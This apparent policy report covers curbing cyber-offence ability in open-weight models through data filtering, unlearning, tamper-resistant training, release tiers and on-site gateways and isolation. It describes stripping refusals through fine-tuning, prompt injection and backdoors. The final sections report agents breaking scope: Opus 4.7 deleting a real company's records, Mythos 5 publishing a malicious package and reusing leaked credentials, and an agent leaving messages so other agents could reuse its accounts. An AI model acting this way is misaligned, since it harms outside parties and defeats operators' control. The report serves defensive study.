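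Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced that side effect by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens hurt the models' medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. At the largest size they tested, a filtered model needed 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered one to do equally well on medicine, and that multiple grew with model size.

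That trend is encouraging, but it comes from models with at most 1.8 billion parameters (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026), while GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion. The slowdown also applies to a developer who trains without the missing data, whereas an attacker can supply it. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. When researchers fine-tuned the model on those genomes, some of its hazardous abilities improved, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability returned.

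An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien's team found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could look for such documents itself, although a model that knows nothing about a subject may search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

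### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Casper and colleagues read the filtering experiments as showing that removing a whole field of science gives fairly durable results, but removing a narrow topic or a general tendency does not. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, since attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

Filtering training data will probably work less well for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. Much of the danger in biology lies in specific facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, and a filter can look for text that contains them. Creating an exploit depends more on understanding what a program does, finding a mistake in it and writing code that takes advantage of that mistake. Developers want models to understand programs and find mistakes because programmers need both skills to fix bugs, and writing exploit code is a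 special case of programming. Deleting every text about exploits would therefore leave most of the underlying skill in place.

Hacking is also easy to practise on a computer. Several benchmarks detect success automatically, for instance by checking whether an input crashes the target program or the model retrieves a hidden string. The same signals can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so a model can learn from its own attempts without training on written accounts of attacks. A model that proposes a laboratory procedure gets no such immediate feedback.

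GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can improve after pretraining. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks on ExploitGym, up from 29. Z.ai's announcement presented coding as the main feature and called the new cyber abilities "emergent".

This is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears, because Z.ai's base model had presumably been trained on a good deal of text about exploits, and post-training may have drawn out knowledge that a filtered base would have lacked. Settling the question would require giving a filtered and an unfiltered base the same post-training and comparing the results. The evidence from gpt-oss is mixed too. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI tried on it had no useful effect, but when OpenAI deliberately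 tried to turn gpt-oss into a hacking model, it still performed worse than o3. An attacker with less money and skill than OpenAI would probably recover less hacking capability.

### Models released with reduced hacking ability

Several developers have tried to limit hacking ability anyway. Reflection AI says it curated Beam's training data to exclude collections of exploits, malware source code, and practical attack instructions. But in describing its pretraining filters, it mentions only duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future models. Both statements can be true if the cyber exclusions applied mainly to later stages of training. In that case, Beam is not a test of the pretraining filtering that has worked in biology.

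Beam is fairly good at hacking for an open-weight model. Reflection tested it on 50 of Irregular's private challenges, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. It beat every other Western open-weight model but trailed the leading open models. In a separate assessment by Irregular, it succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts on average, depending on the type of task, but completed none of the long CyScenarioBench attacks.

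Beam was useful to attackers on short tasks despite the exclusions. The exclusions may have made it less useful, but these results cannot show that, because the models compared also differ in size, data and training. Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most models solved nearly all of them, yet it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. This might be because Beam programs well but was trained on little text about routine attacks. The pattern might also be due to chance, given so few challenges, or to the general-purpose agent software that Reflection used. Refusals could have lowered the score too, since Reflection also trained Beam to decline cyber requests.

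Code made up about 35% of the tokens in Beam's pretraining. Reflection then put the model through one of the largest reinforcement learning runs any open developer has reported, which included practice in software engineering and command-line use. If hacking skill grows out of coding skill, this kind of training would produce it whether or not the developer filtered exploit collections out of the training data.

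Tencent and Moonshot have done something similar in China, where the government has proposed an export ban on AI tools for certain kinds of attack. According to the reporters Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They describe recent Chinese models as weaker at offense and better at defense. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no current method removes all the risk.

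"Reduced" could mean that the developer filtered the training data, skipped the part of post-training that teaches exploitation, or taught the model to refuse. Someone could probably remove refusals for a few thousand dollars, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Teaching the model a skill it never learned would take more training and suitable data. Anyone assessing Hy4 or K3.1 Pro needs to know which method the developer used and how the model scored before and after the change.

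An attacker may also not need to restore anything, because the more dangerous Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already available to download. A weaker successor therefore takes no ability away from attackers. It helps later, when a new model would otherwise have been much more capable than the older ones.

We cannot tell from Beam's published scores how well its limits would hold up against fine-tuning. Irregular judged that Beam "in its tested form" would not materially change the threat from hackers, but an attacker can change that form. Reflection itself offers Beam as a base for fine-tuning, under a licence that permits it. A test of malicious fine-tuning, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would settle the question. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

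### Unlearning

A developer who finds a dangerous ability after pretraining would have to repeat pretraining on filtered data to remove it by filtering. Unlearning takes much less compute. The developer continues training the model on examples of the unwanted subject until it handles them badly, while training on other examples to preserve its general skills.

Unlearning can make a model appear ignorant of a subject, but the effect rarely lasts. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps, about as long as ordinary refusal training lasts. A model that had lost the knowledge should take much longer to relearn it, so the quick recovery suggests that unlearning mostly hides the knowledge. Models trained without the material resist fine-tuning for thousands of steps.

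In O'Brien's experiments, some unlearning techniques stopped a model from using hazardous information even when the prompt contained it, which filtering had failed to do. But this protection also failed when the testers modified the model. It might still be useful on a company's own servers, where staff can give the model documents but cannot retrain it.

Some researchers have tried teaching models false beliefs about dangerous procedures, so that users who ask for help get answers that do not work. These beliefs often fail to carry over to related questions, and changing one belief can disturb others. The approach looks especially unpromising for hacking, because an agent that runs a faulty exploit sees it fail within seconds and can try something else. A model with false beliefs about software would also give bad advice to people repairing it.

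*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to stop a released model from later acquiring a chosen ability through training on harmless-looking data with no direct connection to that ability, while preserving the model's normal usefulness. This is closer to the problem posed by hacking than the aim of most defences, which is to preserve refusals or general safety. Applied to exploits, such a method would have to let a model become better at programming without becoming better at hacking, and it is unclear whether the two can be separated that finely.

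### Training against later modification

Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack on its weights. In the most direct version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less. Written out, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

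U(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

Here U(θ) measures how badly the model does useful work, A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack, and H measures the attacked model's harmful ability. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for more resistance.

The weak point is the developer's choice of which attacks to simulate during training. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and a defence that stops one kind of modification can fail against another. The attacker sees the finished model and can pick an attack that the developer left out. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to make the simulated attacks stronger, which should help as long as the real attacks resemble them.

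Defences against fine-tuning have tended to prove weaker in outside tests than their developers claimed. Developers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. The best result that Casper and colleagues could find from outside testers was resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step usually processes several examples, but the outside testers still broke defences that had seemed secure. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to seriously damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

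*TamperBench* (2026) aims to make claims of tamper resistance comparable. According to the paper, studies differ in the attacks they use, the attackers they assume and the way they measure success. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine attacks, which include harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attempts to remove safeguards. Others can repeat the tests with the published tools.

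Even a defence that met its developers' claims might not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The price rises with the size of the model, and a very large one like GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker can rent. Suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle in biology, where some of it is hard to get. For hacking, an attacker can use public practice challenges, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

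### Testing a claim of durability

A developer who says that a safeguard will survive release should be able to say how much money and working time testers spent trying to break it, including the cost of finding data. The number of training steps means little by itself, because the cost of a step depends on the model and on how many examples it processes. Anthropic's $4,400 is a sensible minimum for a model of GLM-5.3's size, since one company has already spent that much on a single modification. A developer worried about state attackers would need to spend far more on testing.

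The testers also need to try many modifications and report the worst result. Suppose each attack independently has a 5% chance of getting past a defence. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). The attacker can keep the copy that worked and delete the others, so an average result would understate the risk. People who did not build the defence should choose at least some of the attacks.

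The attacked model then has to go through the same hacking tests as before, with the same tools and budget. Where the developer also has a version without the safeguard, the share of the lost ability that the attack recovered is

R = (score after attack − score with safeguard) / (score without safeguard − score with safeguard)

If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without the safeguard, 10 with it and 34 after the attack, then R is 24/30, or 80%. Training a second, unprotected copy of a very large model for this comparison would be expensive, so a developer might have to use two smaller models, one with the safeguard and one without. The developer can also compare the attacked model with the best open-weight model already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

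The developer should measure the damage to defensive work separately, by testing the model on tasks such as finding and repairing flaws or analysing malware, and should record how often it refuses legitimate requests. The refusal rate alone would not show whether a model that agrees to help is still able to. An overall coding score could also miss the damage, because a model might write ordinary software as well as before but no longer be able to recognise an attack in progress.

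## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot take back published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually came down, but copies still circulate. Language models also spread quickly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August 2026, and by 2 September noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the original. It also found several compressed versions that other people had made, one of which had 74,544 downloads. If Z.ai had then deleted its own page, all of those copies would have remained.

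A developer who holds the weights back today can still publish them next month. Suppose p is the probability that further testing leads the developer not to publish, H is the harm this would avoid, and D is what legitimate users lose during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile if p × H is greater than D. If the developer intends to publish on a fixed date whatever the tests find, p is effectively zero, and the delay is useful only for strengthening safeguards and giving defenders time to prepare.

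### Steps in the decision

Before testing the model, the developer should define a red line, a level of danger at which it will not publish the weights. If it waits until it has the results, it will be tempted to draw the line just above them. The line should describe something an attacker could do, for example "with its refusals removed and $1,000 of computing, the model takes over a defended company network without human help". Testers can check that on a cyber range, but a phrase like "significantly increases cyber risk" is too vague to check.

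The developer also needs a safety margin below the line. A provider can retest a hosted model when better tools appear and restrict it if necessary, but the margin for a published model has to allow in advance for better tools and for anything the tests missed.

The next step is to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm expected if the developer publishes the weights minus the harm expected if it does not. A new model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally capable one, but the comparison has to be with models they can use. A closed model whose provider monitors users and bans some of them is a poor substitute for an open one, and an attacker with a single computer can't run an open model that needs a data centre. A new model that is no better at hacking can therefore still add risk if it runs on cheaper hardware.

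GLM-5.3 added a good deal by this measure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, the strongest open competitor, and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, with equal token budgets, GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many tasks as Kimi K3. Claude Mythos 5 was still well ahead, with 78.0% on ExploitBench, but its weights were not available to download.

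The developer has five main options. It can withhold the model altogether, offer it only as a hosted service, share it with vetted organisations, delay the weights until a date or condition, or publish them immediately. Giving vetted organisations access through a hosted service is safer than handing over copies, which a recipient could leak. The developer can choose a more open option later, but it cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

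Finally, the developer should record the reasons for its decision, including the red line, the test conditions, the comparison models and the date, who approved the release, and what result would have led it to withhold the weights. Outsiders can use that last item to judge whether withholding was a serious possibility.

### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and offered it first as a hosted service. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The weights came out after eleven days, three days early.

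During those eleven days, Z.ai could see how people used the model and close their accounts. It also reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes. The restriction gave those partners a short head start, but it stopped protecting anyone else once the weights were public, because people can download them from GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page without requesting access. Anyone who then spent a few thousand dollars removing the refusals could use the abilities that Z.ai had reserved. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

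Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while still holding back those of the full GLM-5.3. Flash was the version that later built a cheap exploit in Anthropic's tests. A developer that stages a release needs to test each version separately, since a smaller one may already be dangerous and will run on cheaper machines.

Z.ai also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It classed over 1,000 as critical or high severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company offered to scan other open-source projects for their maintainers. Of all Z.ai's measures, this one could do the most lasting good, because an attacker with the weights cannot exploit a flaw once maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix.

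But the ledger counts flaws found, and far fewer may have been repaired. Eleven days is very little time for maintainers to write fixes and for users to install them. Z.ai could have tied the release to progress on repairs, for instance by waiting until maintainers had fixed an agreed share of the serious flaws. Even then, attackers might have used their own copies of the model to search private software that Z.ai never scanned.

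The licence requires some very large companies to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model for any commercial purpose. The clause, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), applies if a company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 months. The licence defines Model as a Service as giving others access to run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. It excludes products that build the model into particular features, and services that only pass requests to someone else's copy.

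A large carmaker with no such business could therefore run GLM-5.3 internally without a review, while a large cloud company would need one even for internal commercial work. The licence doesn't define "affiliates", so some companies will be unsure whether they need a review.

A review could be useful if Z.ai made large cloud companies monitor their customers for hacking, since these companies serve many people. But the clause lets Z.ai set the review's scope and method, within reason, and does not mention monitoring. It also does not apply to smaller hosts, private users or Flash, which has a standard permissive licence, and criminals can ignore it. Z.ai may also have had commercial reasons for the clause. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign commercial agreements, and Brand and Lambert see both licences as part of a shift by leading Chinese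 developers towards more restrictive terms.

### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek used to say that it publicly released all its model weights. On 3 December 2026, it published a policy under which it might withhold some. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

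| Tier | Model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis must show a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally; committee approval |

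DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service. It assesses hosted and open release separately, so approval to offer a model through its website does not cover publishing the weights (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*, 2026).

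Assigning a tier can be difficult even with good test results. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws. That result would suggest L3. On ExploitBench it was more than 20 points behind Mythos 5 but well ahead of Kimi K3, which would suggest L2. A cautious developer would use the higher tier, because an attacker can pick whichever task the model does best.

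The committee that decides on L2 and L3 models has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Several of these teams have a commercial interest in releasing the model, and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep commitments like DeepSeek's when safety conflicts with profit.

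DeepSeek has made some outside checks possible. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the result on 25 November. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) also reports that DeepSeek promised to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. But the policy requires only an internal record of the safety margin. Unless DeepSeek publishes the analysis behind it, outsiders cannot tell whether an L3 model came close to the red line.

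### Alibaba's closed flagship

In late 2026, Alibaba went further than Z.ai by launching its flagship Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised to release smaller versions and added stronger security measures to the flagship. By 4 December, Alibaba had published the weights of a smaller version with 35 billion parameters.

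It is unclear how much safety influenced the decision. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) places it among Chinese companies' responses to official concern about hacking. But Alibaba had a commercial motive long before the proposed ban, because a company that keeps its best model closed can charge everyone who uses it. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces Alibaba's closed flagships back to Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and links them to a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years.

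Alibaba did not follow that approach consistently. By September 2026 it had published the weights of the largest version of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and then it withheld the weights of its next flagship model. A change in its view of the risk or in its business strategy could explain this.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Marginal-risk reasoning makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if attackers already have an equivalent. Over many releases, however, it can justify almost any level of danger, because each developer compares its model with the best one already available, publishes something slightly more capable, and raises the baseline for the next.

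Suppose a rule allows a developer to publish any model that scores no more than 10 points above the best open model on ExploitBench. Kimi K3, at 32.2%, would pass because it is 7.8 points above GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3, at 54.4%, would fail. But if other developers first published models scoring 42% and then 52%, GLM-5.3 would pass unchanged. Every release would have satisfied the rule, yet attackers would have access to a model scoring 30 points higher than GLM-5.2.

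DeepSeek's tiers share this weakness. When a rival publishes a stronger model, the boundary between L1 and L2 moves up, so a model that needed a red-line analysis one month may need only the ordinary safety assessment the next. The L3 boundary rises as the best closed models improve. If the best open model has already crossed a red line, a slightly less capable model could still fall into L1.

The same logic can weaken other safeguards. One safety framework hosted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, requires strong protection against theft for unreleased weights but exempts models less capable than open-weight models already on the market. The exemption is reasonable for any one model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but each time open-weight models improve, it extends to models with greater capabilities.

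A developer can guard against this by measuring the total increase since a fixed date as well as the increase since its last release. It should also apply its red line to every model, including those less capable than the best open-weight models. These steps will not fully solve the problem, because once someone else has published a model beyond the line, a developer who withholds a similar one gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Red lines would work much better if the leading open-weight developers agreed on them before any of them crossed one.

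### The dispute over openness

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Their main security argument was that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

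Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which supports the case for publishing weights. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its systems. Papadatos is right that giving attackers and defenders the same access does not make them equally fast. Unlike Hugging Face, most hospitals don't have skilled engineers who could put an open model to work during an emergency.

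Letting vetted defenders use a hosted model would meet some defenders' needs without giving attackers the weights. Z.ai offered its security partners this kind of access before the release. But a defender might not qualify, might be unable to send confidential evidence to an outside company, or might need help before vetting is complete. These gaps are a good reason to make vetted access faster and broader. They are also a reason to release some open models, though not necessarily the most capable ones, for defenders who cannot use an outside service.

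Independence from vendors is harder to provide without publishing the weights. TensorFeed contrasts the US order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.2 the next morning, which came with a promise of open weights that no government could later recall. That is a considerable advantage for a foreign ministry or hospital that relies on a model every day. But a dangerous release is permanent for the same reason, so a developer cannot offer complete independence and keep the power to withdraw the model.

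The two sides also disagree about whether openness makes models safer. The July letter says that it increases transparency, and outsiders have learned a lot from GLM-5.3. Anthropic could measure what it took to strip the model's refusals only because it had the weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was "at least as likely". Scrutiny can reveal a weakness in an open-weight model, but the developer can fix it only in later versions. A developer could get some of the same scrutiny by giving a few outside testers the weights under controlled conditions before deciding whether to release them.

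Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after GLM-5.3's launch that models like it would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Of the letter's signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Google and Microsoft rent out computers to run them.

Opponents of restriction can also argue that it is futile if competitors publish anyway. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* considers the possibility that open models keep pace with the frontier and make American companies' precautions pointless, but suggests that China may grow more cautious once models become truly dangerous. Chinese policy supports both caution and openness. Xi Jinping called in July for AI that stays under human control. That same month he called for the country to "encourage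 open source and openness", as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*.

Events since then somewhat support the second possibility. Z.ai delayed its weights, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities, and DeepSeek set conditions for its future releases. None of this guarantees that the next dangerous model will stay closed, but withholding weights can help even if a competitor eventually publishes an equivalent. If the competitor takes four months, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws, compared with the eleven days they had before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

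## Restricting access, tools and network reach on site

An organisation that lawfully runs a cyber-capable model on its own machines can rebuild most of a provider's safeguards. It also decides which tools and networks the model can reach. Controlling that access is its most useful power, because an exploit does no damage until a program runs it against a target.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that the guardrails in closed models can stop defenders from finding and patching security holes. Defenders may therefore prefer an open-weight model, but then they can't rely on it to refuse harmful requests.

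Suppose a tester tells such a model to attack a payroll system that is outside the job, and the model complies. It writes a command, the scaffolding runs it, and the traffic reaches a firewall, which passes or drops traffic according to fixed rules. If no rule allows traffic to the payroll system, the firewall drops it and the attack fails. The same rules apply whatever the tester intends and however the prompt is worded.

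A local classifier is much easier to avoid, because anyone who can read the weights file and run software on a suitable machine can reload the model without it. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) places an AI system's controls in the harness, or scaffolding. That works only if the model's users cannot edit the harness, so the most important controls should run on machines those users do not administer.

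For decades, computer security has used least privilege, separation of duties, dual authorisation and blocking network traffic by default. The US standards agency NIST lists all four in SP 800-53, its general catalogue of controls. In 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI systems, including agents. It makes sense for a deployer to start with controls on the model file, because the later steps assume that the deployer knows which model is running.

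### Checking the model file

A model's origin can be hard to trace. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, warn that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

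The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files with cryptographic hashes and accepts only secure file formats (Uren, 2026). A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. The deployer computes the hash of its own copy and compares it with the one the developer published. If the file and the hash came from the same web page, the check proves little, because an intruder who replaced one could have replaced the other.

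A digital signature closes that gap. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. Google (2025) recommends signing models because nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether someone has tampered with them. It adds that model files sometimes contain arbitrary code as well as weights. The file format therefore matters, because some formats can run commands as soon as a program opens the file, while others hold only numbers and descriptions of them.

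The deployer should keep a register of approved models that records the source, version and hash of each. The server should check a model's hash against the register every time it loads the model, because a single check on arrival would miss a change that someone inside the organisation made later. An intern at ByteDance, for example, sabotaged the company's internal models. Fine-tuning or compressing a model also changes its hash, so each altered copy needs its own entry.

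The register should also record which products depend on each model. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny reports that the company could replace most of them almost immediately, but might need up to six months to replace one embedded in a larger system. If a deployer discovers such a dependency only after finding a problem with the model, it must either keep running a suspect model or stop the service.

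A matching hash shows that the deployer has the file the developer published, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. Educated Guesswork warns that a local model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously. Someone can train a backdoor into a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, though that could have causes other than a deliberate backdoor.

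In 2024 the US National Security Agency, with CISA, Britain's NCSC and other partners, advised organisations to inspect imported models in a separate secure zone before deploying them. Inspection may still miss a backdoor, so DoorDash says it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. This principle is sound because a deployer can accept some doubt about how a model was trained as long as the controls around it would contain a malicious one.

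### One gateway

A gateway is a server that every request to the model must pass through. The machine running the model accepts connections only from the gateway. When a tester starts a session, the gateway checks the tester's identity, looks up their permissions, and forwards the prompt. If the model proposes an action, the gateway checks it against the same permissions before any tool runs. The gateway is also the natural place to run classifiers and keep logs.

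Ordinary users should have no account on the model's machine and no permission to read the weights. An administrator needs both, and can therefore start the model without the gateway. The deployer should choose an administrator who does not run tests, and should have a third person manage the firewall.

Guarding an open-weight model file has limited value, because an employee who wants an unfiltered copy can download one at home. That copy has no connection to the employer's internal systems and none of its passwords, so a deployer with little time should spend it on securing networks and credentials. Guarding the file matters more for a closed model, or one that the organisation has trained on its own secrets, because a thief could not get the same file elsewhere.

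A gateway can also choose which model handles each task. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*, DoorDash's automatic code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. This saves money, but in a hospital or ministry the same rule could send confidential material to an outside company whenever a task looked difficult, so the gateway there should list only local models.

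AI code reviewers and hacking agents both read text that strangers may have written. A file on a target machine can contain hidden instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as prompt injection. If the gateway checks every proposed action against the session's permissions, it doesn't need to determine whether the action originated with the tester, the model or a planted file.

### Named people and written permission

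Each session should be tied to one named person and one written authorisation. Shared accounts make it impossible to tell who asked for an attack, and they keep working after someone leaves the organisation. The authorisation should come from the owner of the systems and list the permitted targets, dates and actions, any exclusions, and a phone number for stopping the test. The gateway needs the same information in a form it can enforce, with targets written as network addresses.

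Defining an AI's permitted targets by network address is safer than defining them by name. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was working on a hacking exercise with a fictional target company. It found a real company with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network allowed a connection. None of the prompts in this incident or three related ones specified which systems were in scope.

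Telling the model its limits helps. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But in a similar experiment with Claude Mythos 5, making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A deployer should therefore state the scope in the prompt and also enforce it outside the prompt.

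The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A tool that ends the session and reports "no solution found within scope" would take very little work to add.

### Tools and credentials

A deployer can give an agent a few narrow tools instead of a general command line. For instance, a scanning tool can check each address against the authorisation and refuse any that isn't listed. The tool's code enforces this restriction, so repeating a forbidden request doesn't change the result.

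Penetration testers usually need more freedom than this, because much of their work is writing small programs for unexpected situations. An agent that can write and run its own programs can write a scanner without the address check. Once a session includes a general command line, the list of tools no longer limits the agent much, and the deployer has to rely on the network around the machine to restrict it. Narrow tools are therefore best for routine work that needs no improvisation, such as checking which servers lack a patch.

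Credentials need similar care, because an agent with a valid password can use a permitted connection to get into other systems. The deployer should issue each session its own credentials, which work only on the listed targets and expire when the session ends. The deployer should also plan for passwords that the agent finds while it works. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model used credentials leaked from one outside system to enter a security vendor's database. A laboratory that copies real servers for testing should replace every password and key on the copies, so that any the agent finds there won't work elsewhere.

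Sessions should not share storage. During tests at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. A deployer can prevent agents from passing information between sessions on its own machines by starting each session on a clean machine and letting only people carry results from one session to the next.

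### When isolation failed

In three sets of incidents in 2026, agents got out through networks that people thought they understood. In the Anthropic cases, an outside partner had built the hacking exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it with access. Four Claude models reached real systems in a total of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

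Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away plain signs that the systems were real. Both explanations matter to a deployer, but the operational one is easier to act on. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned.

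Deployers also can't yet rely on better-behaved models. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. At an independent 30% risk per session, the chance of at least one harmful action in ten such sessions would be about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on a real network, but a deployer can't safely assume that.

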